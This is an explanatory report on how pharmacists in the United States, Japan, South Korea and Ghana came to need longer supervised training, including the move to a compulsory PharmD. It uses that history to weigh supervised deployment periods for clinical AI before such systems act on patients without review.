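# Supervised training before licensure: what pharmacy's move to the PharmD suggests for AI in clinical care

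## Licences, supervised training and clinical AI

A licence is legal permission to practise a profession, which a public authority grants and can take away. In the United States, each state licenses its own pharmacists. Since the early 2000s, first-time applicants have needed a Doctor of Pharmacy (PharmD), a professional doctorate centred on patient care rather than research. Students spend a good part of the degree in pharmacies and hospitals, caring for patients under the supervision of a practising pharmacist. Several other countries have also lengthened their supervised training for pharmacists.

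Clinical AI, meaning software that uses AI to diagnose patients or to advise on, prescribe or manage their care, has no such common path. A federal regulator reviews some products, a hospital committee reviews others, and some reach the public with no outside check. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have clinicians check an AI system's decisions on real patients for a time before letting it act alone. Judging how well this compares with pharmacy training requires some detail about both.

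### How a student becomes a pharmacist

Before any student enrols, a pharmacy school needs its degree programme accredited, or approved, by the Accreditation Council for Pharmacy Education (ACPE). Associations of pharmacy schools, pharmacists and state regulators each appoint three members of ACPE's board, and ACPE appoints a tenth from the public. State boards of pharmacy require US applicants to have a degree from an accredited programme before they sit the national licensing examination, according to ACPE's *Accreditation Standards and Key Elements for the Professional Program in Pharmacy* (2024). This makes the PharmD the entry-to-practice degree, the lowest degree with which a person may seek a licence. Accreditation is meant to identify programmes with too few teachers, too few hospital places or gaps in the curriculum. Because it assesses the school rather than each student, an accredited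 school can still graduate someone who cannot safely dispense blood thinners.

The other requirements apply to the person. Ruth, an imaginary student, wants to become a pharmacist in Utah, which also runs pilots of clinical AI. She needs at least two years of undergraduate courses before pharmacy school, according to *A review of American pharmacy* (Knoer, Eck and Lucas, 2016). ACPE then requires at least four academic years for the PharmD and a live interview with every applicant to assess traits that grades do not show. Under the Utah Code's *Licensing* provisions, Ruth also needs an intern licence to train. She must pay a fee and undergo a criminal background check to get it, and it normally lasts no more than five years.

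Ruth then does rotations, which are blocks of supervised work with real patients. She fits at least 300 hours of introductory rotations around her classes, including at least 75 in a community pharmacy and 75 in a hospital or health system. Simulated practice does not count. Once she has passed all her required classroom courses, she spends at least 36 weeks, or 1,440 hours, on advanced rotations of at least 160 hours each. These must include time in a community pharmacy, an outpatient clinic, a hospital pharmacy and a ward of adult inpatients. The work is normally unpaid. The two minimums add up to 1,740 hours, the same number given in *Apply for a Pharmacist License*, the checklist from Utah's Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL).

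On each rotation Ruth works under a preceptor, a practising pharmacist who supervises and assesses her. The Utah Administrative Code's *Operating Standards* require preceptors to hold an active licence and to have practised for at least the past year. A preceptor may supervise up to two interns per shift, or five at events such as vaccination clinics. The preceptor logs Ruth's hours, evaluates her work and is responsible for what she does as an intern. Rotations are meant to reveal problems that a written test tends to miss, such as a student who knows the right dose but freezes when a patient argues, or one who overlooks an allergy because the phone rang.

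After graduation Ruth sits two examinations. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), the state regulators' association, runs the North American Pharmacist Licensure Examination (NAPLEX). NABP's *NAPLEX* page describes it as a test of general practice knowledge and "just one component" of licensure. The other examination covers pharmacy law, and Utah uses its own version. NABP's *Exam Services* page gave June 2026 as the launch date for a uniform law examination that states can adopt instead. Because the NAPLEX tests graduates of every school to the same standard in every state, it is a check on schools that pass people too easily.

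The licensing exam, the NAPLEX, stops a fair number of pharmacy graduates. NABP's *Ten Year NAPLEX and MPJE Pass Rates* (2025) shows the first-attempt pass rate falling from 94.3% for 2014 graduates to 77.5% for 2024 graduates, though NABP does not vouch for data from before 2021, which are self-reported. For the class of 2025 the national rate was 86.8%, according to Washington State University's *Pharmacy graduates lead the Pacific Northwest with top licensure pass rates* (2026). A nine-point rise from one class to the next is a good reason not to treat the pass rate as a direct measure of new pharmacists' skill. Even so, about one in eight graduates in the class of 2025 failed the first time, after their schools had judged them ready. They can retake the exam, within limits. Under a rule proposed in the Utah Office of Administrative Rules' *Utah State Bulletin* (2025), a candidate who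 fails three times would need the board's approval for another attempt, and one who fails five times would have to complete another pharmacy programme.

After passing both exams, Ruth applies for her licence. Her fingerprints go to the state's criminal records bureau and the FBI, and her new licence is conditional until the results come back. If they show that she misreported a criminal history, the state revokes the licence immediately and hears her objections afterwards. She must also have no physical or mental condition that would prevent her from practising safely. To keep the licence, she must complete 30 hours of continuing education every two years.

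A pharmacist's state licence is broad, but a hospital that hires her will often add its own checks and limits. Knoer and colleagues describe credentialing, in which the employer verifies her licence and experience, and privileging, in which it decides which services she may provide there.

### Supervision that falls one task at a time

Hours are a crude measure, because Ruth could log all 1,740 and still be bad at one part of the job. Pharmacy schools also divide the job into entrustable professional activities, which are defined tasks that a trainee may do with less supervision once somebody trusts her to do them. *AACP Curriculum Outcomes and Entrustable Professional Activities (COEPA) 2022*, by Medina, Farland and colleagues, lists 13 of them for the American Association of Colleges of Pharmacy. They include collecting information to identify a patient's medication problems, filling an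 order, drawing up a care plan and reporting errors.

Teaching a patient to use an inhaler, which falls under one of the 13, shows how the scale of trust works. At first Ruth is only allowed to watch. Under direct supervision, she teaches while the preceptor observes. Under reactive supervision, she teaches without the preceptor in the room, but the preceptor is on site, quickly available, and gives feedback straight afterwards. Under intermittent supervision, the supervising pharmacist is at a distance, meets her periodically and judges a sample of her work. At the top level, general direction, she decides which tasks need doing and supervises other people.

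Ruth can be at different levels for different tasks in the same week. She might fill orders with help on call while a preceptor still sits beside her for care plans. Medina and colleagues want preceptors to judge how much supervision a student needs for the next patient, which is separate from grading her work with the last one. Reactive supervision only works if the preceptor can trust Ruth to ask for help.

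Medina and colleagues expect a new graduate to reach only the reactive supervision level of the scale, partly because pharmacy practice laws limit what students may do independently. A residency, a further year of supervised training, would be the natural place to reach the higher levels. The law does not require one, although Knoer and colleagues report that hospitals increasingly do. ACPE wants every graduate to be "practice-ready", which means able to do the job safely without direct supervision on the first day of licensed work. The two standards are just about compatible, but the licence also lets Ruth work as the only pharmacist in the building, and nobody has had to certify her for that.

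### How a clinical AI product reaches patients

Suppose a company builds a program that decides whether to renew a patient's blood-pressure prescription. The company begins with bench tests, which run the program on stored cases with known answers, such as old patient records or examination questions. These tests are quick, put no patient at risk, and expose a plainly inaccurate system. They predict much less reliably what happens when the record omits half the patient's drugs, or when a tired doctor accepts a bad suggestion.

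The next stop may be the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices. Under US law software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so the maker's own claims do a lot to settle whether the FDA reviews the product at all. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the ordinary route to market depends on the class:

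- Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale.
- For the middle class the usual route is 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, often without a trial on patients. A new kind of device with no such predecessor can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA classifies it afresh, provided the risk is low or moderate.
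- The highest class needs premarket approval, and for that the maker has to supply evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

After launch, the maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. A change that could significantly affect safety generally needs a new submission. The FDA can order a recall if a device turns out to be dangerous.

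The FDA clears a device for a stated use. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, count more than 1,000 AI tools cleared as devices, most of them for narrow, well-defined tasks. This system works well for a program that flags possible bleeding on a brain scan, but poorly for a large language model, the kind of general text system behind chatbots, because the same model can discuss both a rash and a chemotherapy dose. Bressman and colleagues argue that such breadth strains the device framework, and propose licensing the software instead. Some clinical software needs no device review, because in 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support programs from the definition of a device, roughly those that give a clinician recommendations whose basis the clinician can check independently.

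Hospitals that buy the renewal program vary widely in how they check it. A careful hospital tests it on data from its own past patients, whose ages, illnesses and records may differ from those in the developer's test cases, and keeps counting errors after launch. A less careful one relies on the vendor's figures. These checks are the closest AI equivalent to credentialing and privileging. Ruth goes through those in addition to being licensed, but for a program outside the FDA's remit, the hospital's check may be the first by anyone other than the developer.

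AI gets even less scrutiny when the public uses it directly. Anyone can open a general-purpose chatbot, type in a list of symptoms and pills, and act on the reply. The company may well have run its own bench tests, but it does not sell the chatbot as a medical device, no hospital has vetted it, and no clinician sees the conversation.

### Four stages of use

How much the software does before a human looks matters a good deal to the patient. In silent running, the renewal program works on live cases beside clinicians who do not see its output, and somebody later compares its decisions with theirs, so the patient's care does not change. The next stage is advice to a clinician, who sees the recommendation and then decides. The stage after that is action on approval, in which the program prepares the renewal itself but nothing goes to the pharmacy until a clinician agrees. The difference between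 these last two stages is easy to underrate. When the program only gives advice, the doctor still has to write the order instead of just clicking to approve it.

The last stage is autonomous action, in which the program acts on a patient's case without a clinician approving that case first. It may still pass difficult cases to a human, and clinicians may audit a sample afterwards. In the cases it handles itself, the patient can receive medication before a clinician has reviewed the decision.

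A supervised deployment period is a required stage in which clinicians, called reviewers, check an AI system's decisions on real patients before the system may act autonomously. The simplest measure from their reviews is the agreement rate, the share of the system's decisions that they endorse.

### The two paths side by side

| | Pharmacist in the United States | Clinical AI product in the United States |
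|---|---|---|
| Who or what is assessed | One person, and separately the school | A product, usually for a stated use |
| On what | Coursework, supervised work with patients, two examinations, criminal record | Stored test cases; for devices that need FDA review, equivalence to an earlier device or evidence of safety and effectiveness; sometimes a local trial |
| By whom | Teachers and preceptors, ACPE (for the school), the state | The developer, the FDA if the product needs its review, the hospital if it chooses |
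| For how long | At least four years, with 1,740 hours of rotations; renewal every two years | No set period |
| What can be withdrawn | The licence; the school's accreditation | FDA clearance or approval; the hospital's contract; for a public chatbot, no permission exists to withdraw |

A supervised deployment period would make the right-hand column more like the left. It could borrow pharmacy's fixed training hours, a preceptor responsible for the trainee, a scale of how far the trainee is trusted with each task, a common examination, or a licence that a state can revoke. These were all developed for human students, and it is unclear which would work for AI.

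## How the United States made the doctorate compulsory for new pharmacists

For most of the twentieth century, American pharmacists qualified with a bachelor's degree. From 1950 a few schools offered a PharmD instead, but it led to the same licence. After about fifty years of argument, the doctorate became compulsory for students starting the professional programme from the 2000-01 academic year. The change came from ACPE, the body that accredits pharmacy schools (called the American Council on Pharmaceutical Education until 2003), so the states did not each have to pass a new law.

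### Two degrees for one licence

Urick and Meggs (2019), in *Towards a Greater Professional Standing*, trace the argument to a change in the job. Pharmacists had to mix ingredients for about three-quarters of prescriptions in the 1920s, but only a quarter by 1950 and 1% by 1970, because factories now made the tablets. The American Pharmaceutical Association's 1922 code of ethics kept pharmacists from doing much else with their training, because it barred them from discussing a prescribed drug's effects with customers. By 1969 the code put the patient's health and safety first, and pharmacists in San Francisco had opened a satellite pharmacy inside a hospital, where they prepared each patient's doses and answered clinical questions.

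A national survey of the profession, begun in 1946, recommended a six-year doctorate. The reasons given were that four years was too short for both a general and a pharmaceutical education, and that the four-year degree did not "confer the status that is desired by pharmacists". Most deans of pharmacy schools preferred no change. In 1954 the American Association of Colleges of Pharmacy (AACP) settled on a five-year bachelor's degree, which the survey had specifically advised against, and gave schools until 1965 to adopt it. Flanagan, in *A Short History of the Degree Programs*, quotes a letter from about 1950 by Ivor Griffith, who ran the Philadelphia College of Pharmacy and Science. Griffith correctly predicted that five years would be "only the first step" towards six, though the change took half a century.

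In the meantime the two degrees coexisted. Griffith's college introduced its five-year bachelor's in 1960 and added an optional PharmD on top of it in 1967. The PharmD programme eventually took fifteen students a year. The University of Southern California switched entirely to the PharmD in 1950, and by the mid-1970s the country had 20 PharmD programmes.

In 1984 a task force of the American Pharmaceutical Association endorsed the six-year PharmD as the only entry-to-practice degree. But it counted only seven schools that offered the PharmD alone, compared with 29 that offered both degrees and 37 that offered only the bachelor's. It therefore added that schools should not abandon the five-year degree "until, and if, future developments so warrant". AACP's delegates voted on the question the next year. According to AACP's *Archived Policy*, 78 delegates wanted to keep both degrees and 56 wanted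 the PharmD alone. Urick and Meggs call this a narrow defeat, although the PharmD-only side got just 42% of the vote.

### ACPE sets a date

In September 1989 ACPE published a Declaration of Intent to revise its standards so that it would accredit only PharmD programmes, perhaps as early as 2000. The schools' association had voted against such a change four years earlier and had not yet reversed its position.

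The declaration came six months after the Philadelphia college's own task force had recommended keeping the five-year degree. The college kept planning to offer both degrees. Its 1992 plan had students take three years of classes together and then choose a PharmD, a five-year bachelor's that still led to a licence, or a four-year science degree that did not. After ACPE made its position firmer in 1993, the college abandoned the five-year degree. It stopped admitting students to that degree in 1996, when it graduated 190 bachelors of pharmacy and 45 PharmDs. In 2001 it graduated its last 23 bachelors, alongside 153 PharmDs.

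In 1992 AACP came to support the doctorate as the single entry-level degree, with at least four professional years after at least two years of preparation, and told member schools to start planning for it. In the same year it urged ACPE to "remove its timeline for implementation of the sole entry-level Pharm.D. degree". AACP first wanted a planning process to work out the curriculum, funding and staffing, and what would happen to pharmacists who held the old degree.

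ACPE circulated drafts, took comments, and adopted the new standards on 14 June 1997. Students entering the professional programme from 2000-01 had to take the PharmD, according to ACPE's *Accreditation Standards and Guidelines for the Professional Program in Pharmacy* (2006), and the last student from an accredited bachelor's programme graduated in 2004-05. The change took about fifteen years from declaration to last bachelor's graduate.

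Many schools switched to the PharmD before they had to. The trade report *PharmD or BS degree?* (1997) found that by October 1997, 57 of the 79 schools had an entry-level PharmD and 40 of those offered nothing else. The University at Buffalo (1997) announced its own programme the following month. Recruiters were also telling schools that hospitals wanted PharmDs, so it is hard to know how many would have converted without the declaration. At least one school, Philadelphia, had planned to keep its bachelor's degree before ACPE ruled that out.

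### How a change in accreditation changed the licence

ACPE cannot license anyone, but it made the doctorate compulsory when it stopped accrediting the bachelor's degree, because state boards accept US-trained applicants only from accredited programmes. A school could have kept teaching a five-year bachelor's in pharmacy after 2005, but its graduates could not have become pharmacists. The degree required by state law could therefore get longer without any change to the law's wording.

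Some people in Alaska foresaw that accreditation could make pharmacists train for longer. A bill before the state legislature in 1991 and 1992 was mainly meant to let pharmacists trained abroad apply for a licence. It also corrected the existing law, which relied on AACP to recognise pharmacy schools, by naming ACPE instead, because AACP does not accredit anything. The committee papers in the State of Alaska's *Fiscal Note* (1992) mention written testimony that this change would force applicants to study for six years instead of five and worsen a shortage of pharmacists. One suggestion was to let the state's Board of Pharmacy decide which colleges to recognise.

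Senator Arliss Sturgulewski, who chaired the committee, advised her colleagues to keep ACPE in the bill. Her staff had found that nobody expected a decision on the six-year degree until 2000, and the state boards' association, NABP, had said that the requirement would not apply to anyone who graduated before then. She thought this left time for "ample review", but ACPE decided in 1997. The testimony was right that a state that names an outside accreditor in its law lets that accreditor raise the entry requirement later. Legislators who dislike the result then have to act to undo it.

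Ronald Ziegler, president of the National Association of Chain Drug Stores, objected in 1997 that only individual colleges or state boards had the right to end a degree. He called the change "anticompetitive" and hinted at legal action. He had a point about representation, since neither employers nor patients appointed anyone to ACPE's board. Three pharmacy associations appoint nine of its ten members, and all three had come to support the PharmD in the early 1990s. The tenth seat, now the public's, still belonged to a universities' association in 2006. However, the state regulators whom Ziegler wanted to decide the matter did have three of the seats, through NABP.

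Clinical AI has no accreditor whose approval every state already requires, so requiring a supervised deployment period would need either a new law or a regulator willing to stretch its existing powers.

### What supporters and opponents said

The best argument for the change was based on pharmaceutical care, an idea that spread through the profession after 1989. Under this idea, pharmacists are responsible for whether a drug treatment improves the patient's life, as well as for dispensing the right drug. AACP adopted it in 1991 as the philosophy on which schools should base their teaching. If every pharmacist has this responsibility to every patient, every pharmacist needs clinical training, and an optional PharmD gives it only to the students who choose to stay on.

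Clinical pharmacists were the most demanding supporters. In its comments on the draft standards, the American College of Clinical Pharmacy (1994) asked for 48 weeks of full-time advanced rotations, supervised by faculty who themselves provided pharmaceutical care. The American College of Clinical Pharmacy (1996) repeated the request, calling one academic year, or 30 weeks, "insufficient to develop a pharmacist truly capable of accepting responsibility" for pharmaceutical care. It also wanted the degree to match medicine and dentistry in rigour and length.

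That last demand was partly about status, and some supporters said so openly. In a 1991 planning document, the Philadelphia college noted that nurses and pharmacists were the only main health professionals who did not routinely get a professional doctorate. The college called this "a real discriminator" in practice and hoped the title would improve relations with doctors. A doctor who respects the pharmacist may act sooner on a warning about a dose, but this is a better argument for the title than for another year of training.

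Among employers, the association of independent druggists came to support the PharmD, but the chains never did. Richard Eils, the chains' incoming chairman in 1990, ran more than 1,000 Thrifty stores from California, where he said the PharmD was already the only pharmacy degree offered. He told his members to expect "fewer drug stores, fewer pharmacists, and fewer drug store hours", according to the Pink Sheet's *NACDS New Chairman Eils Promises Grass Roots Mobilization on Cost Containment*. Ziegler saw no reason to abolish the bachelor's degree because, he said, it was producing "graduates who meet the requirements of state boards of pharmacy".

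Supporters replied that those graduates were qualified for a job that was disappearing. In Drug Topics' *Pharmacy education change only constant*, Lucinda Maine, as head of AACP, later described the new degree as recognition "that the dispensing role is not going to be the only role" for pharmacists. This answers Ziegler only if pharmacists do get work beyond dispensing, because a chain pharmacist who spends the day filling prescriptions gets little use out of a rotation on a hospital ward.

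Supporters also had doubts about cost and timing. The American College of Clinical Pharmacy warned that many schools would need significant new resources, and that introductory rotations could overburden "an already scarce clinical teaching resource". According to *Seven key parameters that facilitate clinical pharmacy practice*, the expense to trainees had helped keep the question open since the 1950s. Some resistance was self-interested. Quentin Srnka, who taught pharmacy at the University of Tennessee for 32 years, recalls in Pharmacy Careers' *A New Doctor of Pharmacy Pathway* (2026) that early PharmD holders wanted to keep the professional and financial advantages of their degree. He writes that many clinical teachers resisted giving it to every student.

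Neither side had much evidence. Supporters could point to hospital projects and, by the 1990s, to pilots in Minnesota, Iowa and Asheville that paid community pharmacists for services other than dispensing. These showed that pharmacists could do such work and get paid for it, but not that they needed a doctorate first. Opponents could point to California, which differs from other states in many ways besides its pharmacy degrees, and to reports of pharmacist shortages. The chairman of Alaska's pharmacy board said in 1991 that his company had five vacancies. AACP's members asked in 1992 for "proper studies" of how much proficiency the public needed from pharmacists, but by then ACPE had already named its target year. A useful study would have compared patients of PharmD graduates with patients of bachelor's graduates doing the same job, but none of these letters, policies and speeches cites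 one.

### The rotations that ACPE requires now

The doctorate added some supervised practice, but it also moved a lot of existing practice into the degree. In 1992 an applicant for a licence in Alaska needed a bachelor's degree and at least 1,500 hours as an intern. ACPE's minimum today is 1,740 supervised hours. Srnka notes that a pharmacist licensed in Tennessee in 1968 had done two years of preliminary courses, three years of pharmacy school and a nine-month internship, which he reckons is about as long as the fastest PharmD takes now. Most PharmD programmes are longer than that, and Srnka has an interest in the comparison, as founding dean of a college in Anguilla that issues PharmD diplomas to pharmacists with bachelor's degrees. Graduates used to complete the internship outside their degree as a condition of the licence, whereas rotations are courses that the school has to arrange,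 assess and defend to ACPE.

The current standards took effect in July 2025. Their 36 weeks of advanced rotations are closer to the 30 weeks that the clinical pharmacists rejected than to the 48 they wanted. Some schools went further on their own. Purdue University's programme for students entering in 1999 included 44 weeks of practical experience, according to Purdue News. Beyond the totals and the compulsory settings, ACPE controls other details:

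- The school can place the 150 introductory hours not reserved for community pharmacies and hospitals in any mix of settings that exposes students to patient care.
- The advanced rotations in the four compulsory settings must all take place in the United States or its territories, and most must involve working with other health professions. At their minimum length, they fill 640 of the 1,440 hours.
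- Students choose some of the remaining rotations, but no more than 320 hours can go to electives without patient care.
- Like Utah, ACPE normally limits a preceptor to two students at once. The clinical pharmacists had proposed an ideal limit of three.

ACPE still requires a student to complete the hours even if she could show that she doesn't need them. Suppose Ruth, the imaginary student in Utah, had worked for years as a hospital technician. Her school could excuse her from an introductory hospital rotation if it documented that she had already learned what the rotation teaches, but she would do a different rotation instead and finish no sooner. In 2008 AACP's board wanted a looser rule, under which introductory rotations would last long enough for students to reach defined competencies and schools could use methods such as simulation, which ACPE still does not count.

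Before students begin their advanced rotations, the school must give ACPE evidence that they are "APPE-ready", meaning prepared for advanced pharmacy practice experiences. Besides passing students in their courses, it must measure each one's progress against the outcomes ACPE lists, using tests of both knowledge and performance. ACPE largely lets the school choose the tests. This is a real check before students take on more responsibility for patients, but the school that runs it also needs to keep them on schedule to graduate.

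ACPE watches for lax schools mostly by monitoring their results. In *ACPE's Jan Engle discusses new PharmD standards*, Engle, its executive director, says that every year it checks each school's licensing examination results, enrolment, on-time graduation, finances and graduates' employment. It normally conducts a full review with a site visit every eight years.

### Pharmacists who already had a licence

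The new rule applied only to new entrants. Pharmacists with a bachelor's degree were grandfathered, which meant they kept their licences and could do everything a pharmacist with a PharmD could. Otherwise, the states would have had to send most of the workforce back to school or do without them. Chains and supermarkets alone employed some 80,000 pharmacists in 1997. Grandfathering also meant that the average pharmacist's training would change only as fast as pharmacists retired. Many of the preceptors who supervised the first compulsory PharmD students had no PharmD themselves.

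Some of those preceptors resented it. Srnka, who coordinated student placements in Tennessee during the transition, remembers them asking why the school didn't give them PharmD diplomas too, since they were training its future doctors. In 1993, AACP had refused to support exchanging one degree for the other. It promised instead to help colleges develop realistic programmes for working pharmacists to earn the doctorate.

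The Philadelphia college ran two of these bridging programmes from 1994. One let selected students in the last three years of the bachelor's programme transfer to the PharmD, and the other let practising pharmacists and former students upgrade. Schools taught such programmes largely at a distance, through videotaped lectures, interactive computer links or satellite television, and some let pharmacists learn from patients in their own practices. In 1997 AACP insisted that the bridging degrees meet the full accreditation standards and that ACPE review them too. Under the current standards, a pharmacist on this route must either complete the four compulsory advanced rotations or satisfy the faculty, in a formal assessment, that she has already learned what those rotations teach.

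Few pharmacists took the offer at any one time. About 3,000 were enrolled at more than 45 schools during the transition, according to *More opportunities to practice than there are pharmacists*. That is few compared with the 80,000 in chains and supermarkets, but it isn't surprising, because the degree took years and did not widen what the licence allowed. The route is still open, but AACP's *Non-Traditional Students* limits it to pharmacists with a US licence who either graduated from an accredited bachelor's programme before 30 June 2004 or trained abroad and passed through NABP's certification process.

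Pharmacists trained abroad are also the main exception to the compulsory doctorate. Someone with the equivalent of a five-year pharmacy degree and an unrestricted licence in her home country can practise in the United States without a PharmD if she completes that certification and meets a state's other requirements.

By 2024 two states, Tennessee and Oklahoma, had passed laws that treat "pharmacist" and "Doctor of Pharmacy" as interchangeable titles. Every pharmacist in Tennessee received a new licence with "Doctor of Pharmacy" on it, whichever degree they held.

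## How other countries extended supervised training

The United States introduced a new degree title and long rotations in the same reform, so we can't tell from its history which of them a country needs. Other countries often adopted one without the other. Japan and South Korea lengthened both the degree and the rotations without requiring a doctorate. Ghana's universities introduced a doctorate while a bachelor's degree still led to a licence, and Britain and Australia added a supervised year after a shorter degree. The distinction matters for clinical AI because a program can go through a supervised period, but a degree title would serve no purpose.

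### Japan: six years, and still a bachelor's degree

Before 2006, Japanese pharmacists trained for four years, with only two to four weeks in a hospital or pharmacy. *Evaluation of pharmacy practice program in the 6-year pharmaceutical education curriculum* (Utsumi, Hirano and colleagues, 2015) describes those weeks as observation and the old degree as preparation mainly for drug research.

Japan's education ministry set up its first committee on reform in December 1993, according to its presentation *薬学教育の改善・充実について*. From 1996, two ministries, two pharmacists' associations and two university bodies met to settle the reform. Mochizuki (2010) recalls in *薬学教育* that they got stuck on how long the training should be. One camp wanted six continuous years, while the other wanted four years followed by a two-year master's degree for future pharmacists. Every pharmacy school accepted a common core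 curriculum in 2002, before the length was settled.

In February 2004 the Central Council for Education, which advises the education minister, recommended six years of pharmacy education. In its report, *薬学教育の改善・充実について* (2004), the council argued that treatments had become more complicated and that the public needed better protection from harmful drugs. More patients were also taking their prescriptions to independent pharmacies instead of getting medicines from the doctor. Japan's parliament passed the change that May, and it applied to students entering from April 2006, a little over twelve years after the first committee met.

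The council kept the title of bachelor's degree for the six-year course and allowed schools to retain a separate four-year course for students heading into research or industry. It also ruled out early graduation from the six-year course, partly because so much of the course was practical and, in the council's view, students differed little in how long they needed to learn practical work. The council offered no data for this view, and the American idea of entrustable professional activities assumes that students learn at different speeds.

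If Ruth had trained in Japan, she would have taken a test in her fourth year that every pharmacy school there uses. It has two parts, a computer-based test of knowledge and an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between timed stations and examiners score them on practical tasks, such as explaining a medicine to a patient. She would have had to pass both before starting her rotations. Utsumi and colleagues explain that the test is meant to guarantee the quality of students who will be working without a licence. In Utah, Ruth's own school would have chosen most of the tests she took at this point.

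She would then spend 11 weeks in a hospital and 11 in a community pharmacy, a pattern that *The direction of clinical pharmacy education in Japan* (Hashimoto, Sasaki and Ojima, 2021) also describes. She would take the national licensing examination after her sixth year. Her 22 weeks would be slightly fewer than the roughly 24 the council had in mind, and well short of the 36 weeks of advanced rotations in the United States.

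The number of weeks is also a poor guide to what students do in them. Utsumi and colleagues surveyed students after their hospital rotations and found that 49% of respondents in 2011 and 59% in 2012 had followed the same patients throughout. The increase may partly reflect which schools took part, because the share of respondents from the Tokyo region more than doubled between the two surveys.

Japan also needed far more preceptors. When the bill passed, two Diet committees asked the government to help find them, along with enough hospitals and pharmacies (*学校教育法等の一部を改正する法律案に対する附帯決議*, 2004). The committees also asked for more scholarships, because students would be paying for two more years. The first long rotations began in May 2010, which left six years after the vote to prepare. By 2015, about 20,000 pharmacists had qualified as instructors through workshops on how to teach. Candidates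 needed at least five years' experience, according to Koda's *新カリキュラム対応研修について*, whereas Utah requires one year for its preceptors.

Existing pharmacists kept their licences, which are permanent in Japan (Takeda Mamiya, 2026, *Reforming pharmacy education in Japan*). The health ministry subsidised catch-up training in clinical pharmacy. Any pharmacist with a four-year degree could take it, but Koda writes that it was mainly for recent graduates with little practical experience. Like the old course, the new one led to a bachelor's degree, so older pharmacists had no new title to ask for.

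The losing side also got a concession. Under the transitional rules in the Japanese health ministry's *薬学教育制度及び薬剤師国家試験受験資格の見直しについて* (2004), students who entered a four-year course by the 2017 academic year could still qualify for the national pharmacist examination by adding a master's degree and meeting certain other conditions.

Japan had no accreditor for pharmacy schools until 2008, after it had lengthened the degree. Takeda and Arakawa (2020), in *A Comparative Exploration of Quality Assurance Results by the Third-Party Pharmaceutical Education*, report that the accreditor finished its first round of reviews in March 2020 and told 62 of the 74 schools to improve their rotations.

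By then the number of schools had risen from 46 in 2002, because the government had relaxed its rules for founding universities. About 90% of roughly 10,000 candidates used to pass the licensing examination. By 2020 about 70% of more than 14,000 did, so the country was educating many more students to produce only slightly more pharmacists. The longer course made failure more expensive for the students who never qualified, although it did not cause the expansion.

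In 2022 a Japanese education ministry panel, in *６年制課程における薬学部教育の質保証に関するとりまとめ*, reported concerns about teaching quality and a future surplus of pharmacists. The following year the ministry began restricting new six-year courses and extra places, according to the Japan Pharmaceutical Association's *大学、短期大学及び高等専門学校の設置等に係る認可の基準の一部を改正する告示等の公布について* (2023).

### South Korea: longer rotations, no practical examination

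South Korea made a similar change by government decree. Park and Kang (2021), in *A Study on the Clinical Pharmacy Education based on the Employment Status*, trace it to a 2006 amendment that took effect in 2009. Students spent two years in another university department, then transferred to a pharmacy school for four. A second decree in 2018 ended the transfer system, and since 2022 all 37 schools have offered a single six-year course. Pharmacists with the old four-year degree kept working.

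The health ministry wanted pharmacists to learn clinical pharmacy and newer life sciences. It also wanted a system that would compare well with those abroad as the country opened its markets, and it called the six-year course a worldwide trend. Japan's council had made the same point about other countries. This argument is weak because it shows only that six-year courses were common, and by then several countries were citing one another.

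The Korean pharmacy course includes 35 weeks, or 1,400 hours, of rotations (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2017, *Attitudes to proposed assessment of pharmacy skills in Korean pharmacist licensure examination*). That is almost as long as the advanced rotations in the United States, but some of the time is spent at drug companies and policy organisations, where students may not meet any patients. Only 200 hours in a community pharmacy are compulsory, according to *A nationwide cross-sectional survey of student experiential practice at community pharmacies*, although about 72% of working pharmacists are in community pharmacies. Students can choose to spend up to 600 more hours in one.

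Kim and colleagues describe South Korea's pharmacist licensing examination as a one-day test made up entirely of multiple-choice questions. Only the school and its rotation sites tested practical skills, with a preceptor writing an evaluation of each student and a professor turning it into a grade. When the researchers surveyed professors, preceptors and recent graduates, 42% said that the examination did not assess skills effectively, and about 60% wanted a practical test. Only 466 of the 2,738 people contacted replied, and those who disliked the examination may have been more likely to answer. A practical test did have a precedent in the country, where doctors had been taking a clinical skills test for their licences since 2009.

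### Ghana: a doctorate that the licence did not require

Pharmacists in Ghana did long periods of supervised training on hospital wards decades before any of them had a degree. Koduah, Kretchy and colleagues (2020), in *Education of pharmacists in Ghana*, reconstruct the history from colonial letters, laws, curricula and interviews with five former leaders of the profession. In the 1930s, the government of the Gold Coast, the British colony that became Ghana, trained "nurse-dispensers" to run village dispensaries. These trainees spent their first year and most of their second on the wards, then alternated between the wards and the dispensing school for two more years. Dispensers of this period learned to prepare medicines and to diagnose and treat common illnesses such as malaria.

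Over the next thirty years, pharmacy training led to a higher qualification but included less work on the wards. The colony went back to training nurses and dispensers separately in 1939, because most of the nurse-dispensers had become druggists, leaving it short of nurses. Newly qualified dispensers still worked on the wards for six months, but that stopped after the school moved to Kumasi in 1951. A four-year bachelor's degree, modelled on British courses and focused on the science of medicines, followed in the early 1960s. Graduates had to complete an internship before the licensing examination, but students did not start rotations in health facilities until 2003.

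For about forty years, Ghanaian pharmacists had a higher qualification than the nurse-dispensers but much less clinical training. A major reason was a 1959 act that reserved paid medical practice for doctors and dentists. Because pharmacists could not legally run the village dispensaries, there was little point in training them to do so.

Universities led the move to a doctorate, but health ministers in ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc, also encouraged it. They wanted member countries to train health workers in similar ways so that the workers could move around the region. The deans of pharmacy schools decided that four years were too short to teach the skills pharmacists now needed, and chose a six-year PharmD. This also suited the French-speaking countries, whose courses were already longer. After consulting the regulators and the pharmacists' society, Kwame Nkrumah University of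 Science and Technology started Ghana's first PharmD in 2012. Five other schools followed in 2017 and 2018.

PharmD students do 480 hours of introductory rotations during their first four years and longer, more specialised rotations in their final year. These can be in industry and regulation as well as in hospitals and community pharmacies.

Ghana's schools moved to the PharmD without a rule like ACPE's. In 2020 the Pharmacy Council, which regulates the profession there, still admitted people with either a bachelor's degree or a PharmD to the licensing examination, so the change did not disadvantage pharmacists who already had a bachelor's degree.

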